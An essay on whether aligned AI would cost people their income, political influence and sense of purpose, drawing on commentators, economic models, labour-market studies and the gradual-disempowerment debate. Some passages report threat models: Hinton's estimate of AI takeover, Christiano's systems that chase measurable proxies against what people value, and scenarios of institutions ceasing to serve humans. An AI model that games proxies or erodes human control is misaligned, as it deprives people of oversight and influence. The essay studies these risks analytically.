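# Would aligned AI leave humans without work, power or meaning?

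## The question and what its best-known voices say

Aligned AI does what its developer or user wants and approves. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI is about systems that pursue something nobody asked for. A separate debate is about what happens to people if engineers solve that problem and machines that work as intended can do most human jobs better and more cheaply. Some participants expect mass unemployment and governments that no longer need to listen to the public. Others expect the end of poverty and drudgery, and a few expect both.

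Alignment leaves open whose wishes count. If an insurance company tells an aligned system to handle its claims with a tenth of the present staff, the system does so, even if the dismissed clerks object. Some writers define alignment more broadly. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described solving alignment as getting AI to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". That standard is much harder to meet, because the "we" includes the clerks. Altman also wanted the world to start discussing how to define this collective alignment, so even on his account nobody yet knows what it would require.

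### Three different losses

People could lose their income, which for most of them means wages, their power to make firms and governments take account of them, or their sense of purpose. Writers on AI often treat these as one loss, but a person can easily keep one and lose another. Suppose an agency replaces a translator with software but goes on paying her full salary for life. Her income is safe, but nobody needs her Portuguese any more, and she may discover that being needed was most of what she liked about the job. If the agency had paid her nothing and she had happily taken up translating poems for her friends, she would have lost her income and kept her purpose. Whether her government still has any reason to care what she wants is a separate question in both cases.

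The remedies differ as well. A monthly cheque replaces a wage, but it doesn't give anyone the power to strike, and it may do little for someone who misses being useful.

As of late 2026, AI agents often complete programming work on their own that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has settled mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

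### The worried side

The phrase most people remember, "the useless class", comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) predicted a new class of "people devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value", who would be unemployable, not just unemployed. He argues that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result whether carbon or silicon performs it, so there is no reason to think any human ability will always be beyond machines. He adds that machines don't need to match a whole human being. A hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find mushrooms and bandage wounds, but a taxi driver or a cardiologist fills a narrow niche, and an AI only has to outperform them in that niche.

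Harari's next step is weaker. He wrote that the crucial problem is to create new jobs that humans perform better than algorithms. Many economists would reply that people can earn a living at things they do worse than a machine, provided they have a comparative advantage, which means they give up less than the machine would by doing the task. Harari also read too much into his figures. He cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who in 2013 put 47% of US jobs at high risk from computers, and he presented their figures as the chance that telemarketers (99%) or bakers (89%) would lose their jobs by 2033. Frey and Osborne had estimated whether computers could technically do the work, not how many people employers would then dismiss.

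Harari thought that technology would probably make it feasible to feed and support the useless class even if its members did nothing, and that keeping them occupied and content would be harder. He suggested drugs and computer games. He also expected wealth and power to collect in the hands of a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, or even of the algorithms themselves, since the law already lets corporations own property. The book therefore covers the loss of work, power and meaning, and treats lost income as the easiest to remedy. *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), his speech to the World Economic Forum, raises all three losses again. In it he named the "global useless class" as one way in which technology might disrupt the meaning of human life. He was more careful about jobs than in the book, saying that new ones would certainly appear but that people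 might not learn the skills fast enough.

His recent statements are less about employment than about who makes decisions. At Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AIs to immigrants who will take many jobs and be loyal to a foreign corporation or government, most likely in China or the United States. He asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons that can own property and run companies with no human shareholders. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) the following month, he was asked whether capitalism could survive without human effort, and answered that it "doesn't necessarily need people". He said AI corporations could trade with one another in their own currency, and people would understand this trade no better than a horse understands being sold for a gold coin.

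This could happen even if AI remains obedient. Harari described how to The Economist in August 2026, in a conversation that ИноСМИ published in Russian translation as *ИИ нас победит* (2026). In his account, few people understand the bond market even now, but AI handles such complexity easily. People will therefore hand it more and more financial decisions, each for a sensible reason, and it will build instruments that no human can follow. In the next crash, a president might receive advice from an AI and be unable to judge it. This is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment.

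At other times Harari shifts to a different fear, that AI will stop doing what people want. On stage in London in October 2026, in a conversation published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that "we are still in control" but that history and evolution offer no case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. He may be right, but this argument cannot show that people would lose their influence if AI were *obedient*. The financial example supports that claim better.

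Harari's position on purpose is less clear. At Davos he warned that if humans go on defining themselves by their ability to think in words, "our identity will collapse". The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, objected that people would value a robot that outran Usain Bolt less than they value Bolt, because they care about the human struggle behind the achievement. Harari's own philosophy also seems to contain an answer to his warning. According to The Singju Post, he said that he does not speak in terms of purpose, and that the point of life is to understand suffering and be liberated from it. An unemployed person can do that as well as anyone, perhaps better. The collapse he predicts would then happen to people whose view of themselves he thinks is mistaken.

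Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "It will make a few people much richer and most people poorer," he said, and he blamed the capitalist system rather than the technology. A few months earlier, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he had explained why he expects fewer jobs and not just different ones. His niece answers complaints for a health service. A chatbot has cut the time she spends on each letter from 25 minutes to five, so the service needs a fifth as many people to write letters. Hinton made an exception for work such as health care, where patients would use five times as much if doctors became five times as efficient, and no doctor would lose her job. He thinks most work is more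 like answering complaints, though he gave no measurements to support this.

Hinton has advised the British government to adopt a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He told the Financial Times that it would not be enough, because it does nothing for the dignity people get from their jobs. He says much less about human influence, at least where AI remains obedient. When asked what life is like for a species that is no longer the cleverest, he suggested asking a chicken, but he was talking about machines that take control for themselves. He has put the chance of such a takeover at 10 to 20%. That estimate concerns AI that is not aligned, so someone could reject it and still accept everything he says about his niece's letters.

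### The hopeful side

Altman shares part of Hinton's forecast. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) wrote that AI would shift power from labour to capital and that, unless policy changed, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". The title refers to the decades in which computer chips doubled in power every two years for the same price. Altman imagined the cost of housing, education and food halving every two years, because labour makes up much of the cost of most things and robots would supply it for almost nothing.

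Altman's remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give it new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars, and every adult citizen would receive a payment in cash and shares. Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax would depress prices. That leaves $136 trillion. A levy of 2.5% raises $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which Altman gave as about $13,500. The US poverty guideline for a person living alone was $12,880 in 2021, so the payment would be a comfortable income only if prices fell as far as Altman hoped, or if AI made companies grow much faster than he assumed.

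The land tax comes from Henry George, a nineteenth-century American political economist. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* reports that Altman quietly promoted George's ideas to heads of state on a world tour in 2023. Altman presented universal share ownership as a source of power and autonomy as well as income. But he also wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted range of the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. Citizens who had lost their wages would then live partly on a payment they could change only within narrow limits. Altman did not discuss how this would affect their influence.

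In May 2024 Altman suggested another idea on the All-In podcast, "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. The following year he returned to the distribution of power, in vaguer terms that covered more than money. He said that once alignment is solved, superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expected "whole classes of jobs going away", and a new social contract that would emerge gradually as the world got richer.

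In the 2021 essay, people spend their days caring for others, enjoying art and nature, working for the social good, and doing new jobs that may create little economic value. The 2025 essay argues that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that they will feel important to the people who do them. The comparison has some merit, but an accountant's job today is real even if it looks fake to the farmer, because her clients would be in trouble without her. In the future that worries Hinton, they would be fine without her. Altman's better reason for hope, which Tracey shares, is that people are wired to care what other people think and do and "don't care very much about machines".

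Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, promises more than Altman but gives less explanation. He predicts a "universal high income", meaning that AI and robots will produce enough for everyone to have whatever goods and services they want. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, like playing sport or growing vegetables you could buy. In the interview that ИноСМИ translated, Harari recalls Musk telling The Economist that the government would send cheques to people who lose their jobs, and that this would not cause inflation because AI would produce so many more goods that prices would fall. Harari also recalls Musk predicting the end of money within ten years, and asks why, in that case, he is so keen to save money by cutting aid to Africa.

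Musk's promise does not address people's loss of influence. If the government pays everyone's income, their standard of living depends on what it decides. Musk does worry about purpose. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he asked whether life would have meaning if computers and robots could do everything better than people, and suggested only that humans might give AI its meaning.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the only company head here who treats all three losses, of work, power and meaning, as serious. In the closing part of his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he argued that a task does not lose its meaning because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He was less sure about income, and expected the present economic system to stop making sense in the long run. In "The Adolescence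 of Technology", from January 2026, he wrote that democracy rests partly on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population, and he feared what would follow if it could.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2025 that AI could bring "radical abundance", an end to scarcity. He also said the world would need great new philosophers to work out the implications. In these remarks he was optimistic about income, left the question of purpose open and did not address influence.

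In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of mass unemployment a fallacy, arguing that higher productivity lowers prices, frees up spending and creates demand for new work. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of the same year attacks basic income because "man was not meant to be farmed" and ought to be useful and proud. This view of the value of work is close to Hinton's. If Andreessen is wrong about jobs, the outcome would be terrible by his own view of human dignity, and he has no plan for it. He says little about ordinary people's political influence.

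### What the public fears

Opinion polls can't show who is right, but they do show that the fear of losing work is common among the American public. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults how concerned they were about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", and 71% said they were concerned. The word "permanently" means the question was about something like Harari's unemployable class rather than ordinary job turnover.

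People also worry about depending on AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 53% said greater use of AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better, which gives some reason to doubt that human company would fill the time that work used to take. Pew did not ask what people would live for if nobody needed their work.

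## Economic models: would human work still be paid?

A person can be worth hiring at a wage she cannot live on, so the economists' reply to Harari, that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, is only partly reassuring. Economists who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, argue mostly about how much people would be paid.

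### Why a worse doctor might keep her job

The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example of comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished in 2026. With a certain amount of computing capacity, or compute, an AI can create $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor creates $200 in an hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but its owner gives up $2,000 of engineering for every $1,000 appointment. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. The doctor's opportunity cost is low because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth much, so she has the comparative advantage in medicine.

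The example works only if compute is scarce, because an owner with plenty would use it both to do the engineering and to see the patient. Smith replies that the world's stock of chips is finite at any moment, however fast it grows, and that a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for them. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, people wouldn't hesitate to pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

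That may be so, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the good engineering projects run out, and the best remaining use of the same compute is worth only $500. Competition then pushes the price of an AI appointment down to about $500. If five hours with the human doctor do as much good as one AI appointment, she can charge at most $100 an hour. She still has a job and a comparative advantage in medicine, but her hour is worth half of what it was before.

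Smith's argument also depends on AI facing limits that humans do not, a condition he stresses in the 2026 introduction. Compute is such a limit because human brains don't run on chips, whereas people need land and energy too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but the city land under their stables and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. AI owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. Smith thinks the rising cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years, may hold AI back before energy does. He also expects governments to step in if lives are at stake. Even so, he now presents the post as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

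### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what sets wages if AGI exists and compute keeps growing. In his model, enough compute can do any job, including physical work through machines, though using it for some jobs may be wasteful.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is what the economy needs more of to keep growing, and his examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics as examples.

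Only supplementary work can remain entirely human. AI left medicine to Smith's doctor, but as compute expands, it would eventually take over at least part of every bottleneck. Suppose that people grew all the food and compute did everything else. Compute expands and the population does not, so the economy would have more and more of everything except food. The price of food would rise until using compute on farms became profitable. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck.

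This changes how machines affect the value of a worker. Today the two multiply each other's output: a better oven makes a cook more productive, and so raises what she is worth to a restaurant. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a person contributes only the compute she saves. If it takes five units of compute to replicate her, her work frees five units for something else, and what those five units produce is her whole contribution. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's equation is

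output = A × (machine compute + compute needed to replicate all workers)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Labour and compute are now added together, so a thousand new data centres do nothing for the cook's productivity. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling labour and compute doubles output. A therefore settles at a fixed value and does not dwindle as compute piles up.

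A worker's wage therefore can't exceed A times the compute needed to replicate her, because above that ceiling it is cheaper to use the compute. People in supplementary work that AI isn't used for earn less than the ceiling. So many people are available for this work that the pay is too low to justify the compute. For example, replicating a $200 hour of work by Smith's doctor would take a fifth of the AI's compute. That fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so her ceiling is $400 and she earns less.

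Wages make up about 60% of national income today. In Restrepo's model, this labour share can never exceed the compute needed to replicate all workers divided by the sum of that compute and machine compute. At Restrepo's lower estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for a human brain, replicating 8 billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. When machine compute equals that figure, wages can make up at most 50% of income. When it reaches 10²⁸, the limit is about 0.8%.

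These inputs are illustrative. With Restrepo's upper estimate for the brain, 10¹⁸, the limit on the labour share would be 44% when computing capacity reaches 10²⁸. An AI might also need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job. He estimates that the world's computing capacity is now about 10²¹, far too little for the limit to matter yet. But if compute keeps growing and the population doesn't, the labour share tends to zero whichever estimate is right.

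Workers can earn a decent wage even if their share of total income shrinks to almost nothing. If someone keeps earning $60,000 while the economy grows a thousandfold, her share falls to a thousandth of what it was, but her pay stays the same. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly what they used to, the zone would gain output worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their new ones. A competitive economy already arranges its resources to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise total output, and the new wages must be at least as high as the old.

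The proof covers workers as a group, so some of them could still do badly. When AI masters the last task that required a particular skill, pay for that skill drops suddenly if there is plenty of compute to run the AI, and adjusts gradually if compute is scarce. Restrepo also concedes that the proof no longer holds if the economy depends on other finite resources, because workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

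### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett's pessimism starts from those finite resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labour. In the short run, this could overwhelm the supply of things like factories and railways, which are harder to multiply than software. Over time AGI would build more of those too, and he asks what happens when labour and capital grow together but land does not. His production function is

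output = technology × labourᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ

where a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow n-fold and land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n to the power −c. With an invented value of 0.1 for c, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. Better technology can make up the loss, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would, after 30,000 years, multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

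For most of history, population growth pushed wages down towards subsistence, but they stopped falling there because hungry people died and labour became scarce again. AGI would remove that floor. If a machine can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs to eat, wages can keep falling after people can no longer live on them. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century. These are guesses, as he says, and they don't come from the model. They also cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, charity or government payments of the kind Altman and Musk propose.

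Barnett accepts that people would keep a comparative advantage, but he objects that the principle only determines who should do which task, and is consistent with any wage. Smith's example supports this, since the doctor's pay depended on what compute could earn elsewhere. Barnett disagrees with Restrepo mainly about fixed resources. Restrepo's model has constant returns to labour and compute alone, while Barnett adds fixed supplies of land and energy, so returns diminish. In Restrepo's terms, A would keep falling as compute grew, lowering the wage ceiling.

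Restrepo's discussants agree with Barnett about this assumption, though they don't endorse his forecast. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call constant returns to labour and compute alone a strong assumption, because scarce materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth regardless of AGI. For Restrepo's result to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. They also doubt that compute will grow as smoothly as he assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Slower growth in compute would delay the collapse of the labour share.

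Restrepo's partial answer is that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving tenants worse off. His theorems also describe an economy in which compute grows without limit, which is where finite land and energy should matter most. Barnett's assumption therefore seems better suited to the very long run. Neither model shows whether the shortage would arrive in decades or in millennia.

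### Work that people want people to do

All of this assumes that customers care only about the result. Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks they often care who produced it. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. This could include medicine as well as ballet. AI might take over a doctor's paperwork and even the diagnosis, while patients keep paying extra for a person to deliver the news and support them.

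Imas tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they bid much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI print didn't change. Fortune (2026) described related work in which people would pay roughly twice as much for the same item after learning that others, chosen at random, could not buy it. AI involvement greatly reduced this premium. So people pay more for a human maker, but the lower bids at 500 copies suggest that much of what they want is a personal connection. A doctor can offer that to each patient, but it may be harder for a novelist with a million readers.

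Restrepo is sceptical that people would insist on the human touch. If an AI could diagnose a sick child better than any doctor, he suggests, you probably wouldn't keep the child away from it for the sake of human contact. But Thompson and colleagues point to athletes, whose struggle is what spectators pay to see. No amount of compute can replicate that struggle, so Restrepo's ceiling would not apply to it.

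The number of people who could make a living from such work depends on how customers spend their money as they get richer. Patel worried that these workers would gradually lose their income, because a barista spends part of her wage on machine-made goods but machines don't buy coffee from her. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, replied in the same interview that the outcome could go either way. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, the value of extra ones falls faster than their number grows, and spending shifts towards human services. Something like this has happened with computing: the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen.

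Trammell nevertheless expects the human share to become small. He imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who foresees great wealth and concludes that people will soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Imas declined to make a forecast. He recalled that the economist David Ricardo foresaw machines taking over the jobs of his day, but did not foresee the new service jobs that people would pay for with the money they saved.

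Even if Trammell is right about the share, human services could still pay well. One per cent of an economy a thousand times larger would be ten times today's national income. Barnett also lists a preference for human workers as one thing that might keep wages up.

### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in payroll records from ADP, and rank occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks language models could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower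 than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The decline comes from employers hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them.

The damage is narrow. Experienced workers show no such gap, base pay has hardly moved, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, which suggests that AI is responsible, but other findings weaken that explanation. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18% to 9% once the researchers account for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. Exposed jobs had also boomed early in the pandemic and were losing ground before ChatGPT. A national survey showed a gap of only 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, statistically indistinguishable from zero,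 compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and make no forecast.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, is better designed to find the cause because it records who actually uses AI. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, linked their answers to official records, and compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations were losing ground in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots contributed no more to this decline than firms that had not. The study's weakness is that its records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could complete a day's programming on their own.

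More recent American studies are mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, compared occupations and found that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. That matches the slowdown in hiring in the payroll data. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had raised the number and 2.0% said it had lowered it.

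None of these figures can test a claim about AGI, because the models describe an economy in which machines can do everything, and today people still do essential work in every supply chain. Trammell told Patel that even in American computers and electronics, labour accounts for about half of the value once suppliers are included. While machines still depend on people, better machines can make those people's work more valuable. Restrepo and Barnett would therefore both expect the steady employment of 2026, and a bad market for young programmers doesn't refute Smith, who warned that adjustment could be painful.

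Their disagreement is more about the price of compute, which helps set the wage ceiling. Trammell offered a gloomy reading of Moore's law, in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months. Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips have appeared since. Higher rents would raise the wage ceiling if the compute needed to replace a worker stayed the same. But the chip rents for more because the AI models running on it have improved, and better models may also need less compute to replace a worker, so the ceiling could fall even as rents rise.

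## Institutions and history: would people keep their influence?

Even if wages hold up as Restrepo predicts, they would eventually be such a small share of the economy that a strike by every worker would cut output by less than 1%, and employers could wait it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their other means of influence in a similar way, without any AI rebelling or even wanting power.

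### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, campaigning and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions can't function without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, companies need staff and customers, and a religion needs believers who will teach it to their children. This dependence may have done more than elections to make governments serve their people, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers did much to make states responsive to their subjects.

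If AI can do the work, institutions no longer need the people who do it now. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies mostly produce what consumers want, and most consumers can spend because they earn wages. As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, more production would go to the owners of the machines, or to other machines. A manager who disliked this could check every decision her company's AI made, but she would lose business to competitors that didn't.

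A government could tax AI companies instead of workers. It could also use AI to replace the officials who bend harsh rules and the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Good alignment makes this worse, because the better a government's drones are aligned with what it wants, the more reliably they would fire when ordered.

Culture is the least obvious place where people could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas which ruin their followers have tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that practised celibacy, dwindled to a handful of members. If AI wrote a movement's sermons, spread them and made up much of the audience, the ideology could survive the ruin of its human followers.

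Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less say in decisions. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure food, energy or a place to live, because AI-run businesses outbid them, as Barnett fears. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly once institutions stop needing people. Absolute disempowerment requires further assumptions, above all that no government steps in while its citizens still have some wealth and votes. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, but they don't explain in much detail how people who are rich but have little influence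 would end up starving.

Parts of the argument are older. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes a slow catastrophe in which AI gets ever better at delivering what people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. The systems in his story are aligned only on the surface. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and gradually stop serving people. He blamed competition between the companies, so this could happen even if each system did what its own company wanted.

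### A basic income, worked through

Suppose a country taxes its AI companies and pays every adult $2,500 a month. A former bus driver gets this payment and has no money worries. When she was driving, she paid taxes, and her union could disrupt the whole city by striking. The government had a financial reason to keep her healthy and to educate her children, who would one day pay taxes too. Now she costs the government $30,000 a year and brings in no revenue. If money runs short, cutting her payment is an easy way to save, and she can no longer strike in protest.

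She is also vulnerable in a new way, because the government could stop paying people who join demonstrations. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, since citizens lose their economic leverage over the government and come to depend on it for income. Altman's plan to give people shares as well as cash might help, because confiscating shares is harder than stopping a monthly payment, though shares only have value while courts enforce the owner's rights.

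None of this is a reason to refuse her the money, because without it she would be poor as well as powerless. She also still has her vote. Pensioners live largely on public money without doing paid work, and many democratic governments treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. That is good evidence that elections can protect people who don't work. But pensioners live among taxpayers who expect to retire themselves and whose work the government needs. No country has yet tested whether elections still give people influence when hardly anyone works.

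### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Some governments already rely on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine used these governments as an example to warn that AI could bring an "intelligence curse". They adapted the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies.

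Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people who make them money or who can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes workers gains from good schools, roads and courts. A government that lives on oil needs little more than a way to extract and export it. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments everywhere would face the incentives of an oil state. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share from AI companies rises towards the oil states' figures, which they would take as a sign that governments had begun to face those incentives.

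But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, then spent decades under a single autocrat, and took in just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 to 109.

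The source of revenue alone can't explain why the two countries ended up so different. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money spend it on the public when they fear that the public might overthrow them. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a rebellion. This supports Drago and Laine's view that rulers respond to incentives, but the incentive that helped Omani children was fear of revolt, and tax had little to do with it. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken this incentive too, because surveillance could expose a revolt early and autonomous drones could put it down. They may be right, but the history of oil states can't confirm it, because their rulers have always had to rely on human soldiers.

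Norway is the other exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a press that watched them. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have their institutions in place when the AI boom came.

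But Norway still gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so the government needs its citizens despite the oil windfall. Norway is therefore a good model for spending AI money well, but a poor test of the deeper fear that institutions decay once the public has nothing to offer them.

### Would aligned AI look after everyone?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Aligned AI could invest their money as skilfully as any AI could invest its own. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax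 those wages and give people the proceeds.

Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and the state. People with money would still choose what to watch and read, and they would copy people who were visibly flourishing rather than those whom AI had addicted to junk content. Presidents and chief executives would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

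This argument gives us more reason to expect that humanity would keep its influence than that most people would keep theirs. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and that governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work they didn't need. He even thinks markets could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it. The former bus driver would lose her influence whether machines or forty billionaires made the decisions, so she has little reason to care which.

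Kulveit answered online that they disagree partly about what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out humanity's considered values, he agrees that the scenario depends on misalignment. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and approves, he doesn't, because then it matters whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. If it serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they no longer make. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which descends from medieval royal customs collectors and still works in the king's name, although the king no longer has a say in how the money is spent.

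The example shows that people can keep formal power while losing real influence. It gives less support to Kulveit's claim that this could happen quietly, since English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament's side had to execute Charles I and, forty years later, drive out James II. Davidson therefore asks why today's leaders wouldn't see the danger coming and change the AI's instructions.

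Defenders of the paper also answered his point about investments by noting that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work. If nobody would hire her, a confiscation or a bad investment could leave her with nothing, so her property rights would have to be far more secure than they need to be now. Rich people can lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with a great advantage in wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson would say that the aristocrats lacked good advice, which aligned AI could supply. That seems a fair answer for people who start with something to invest.

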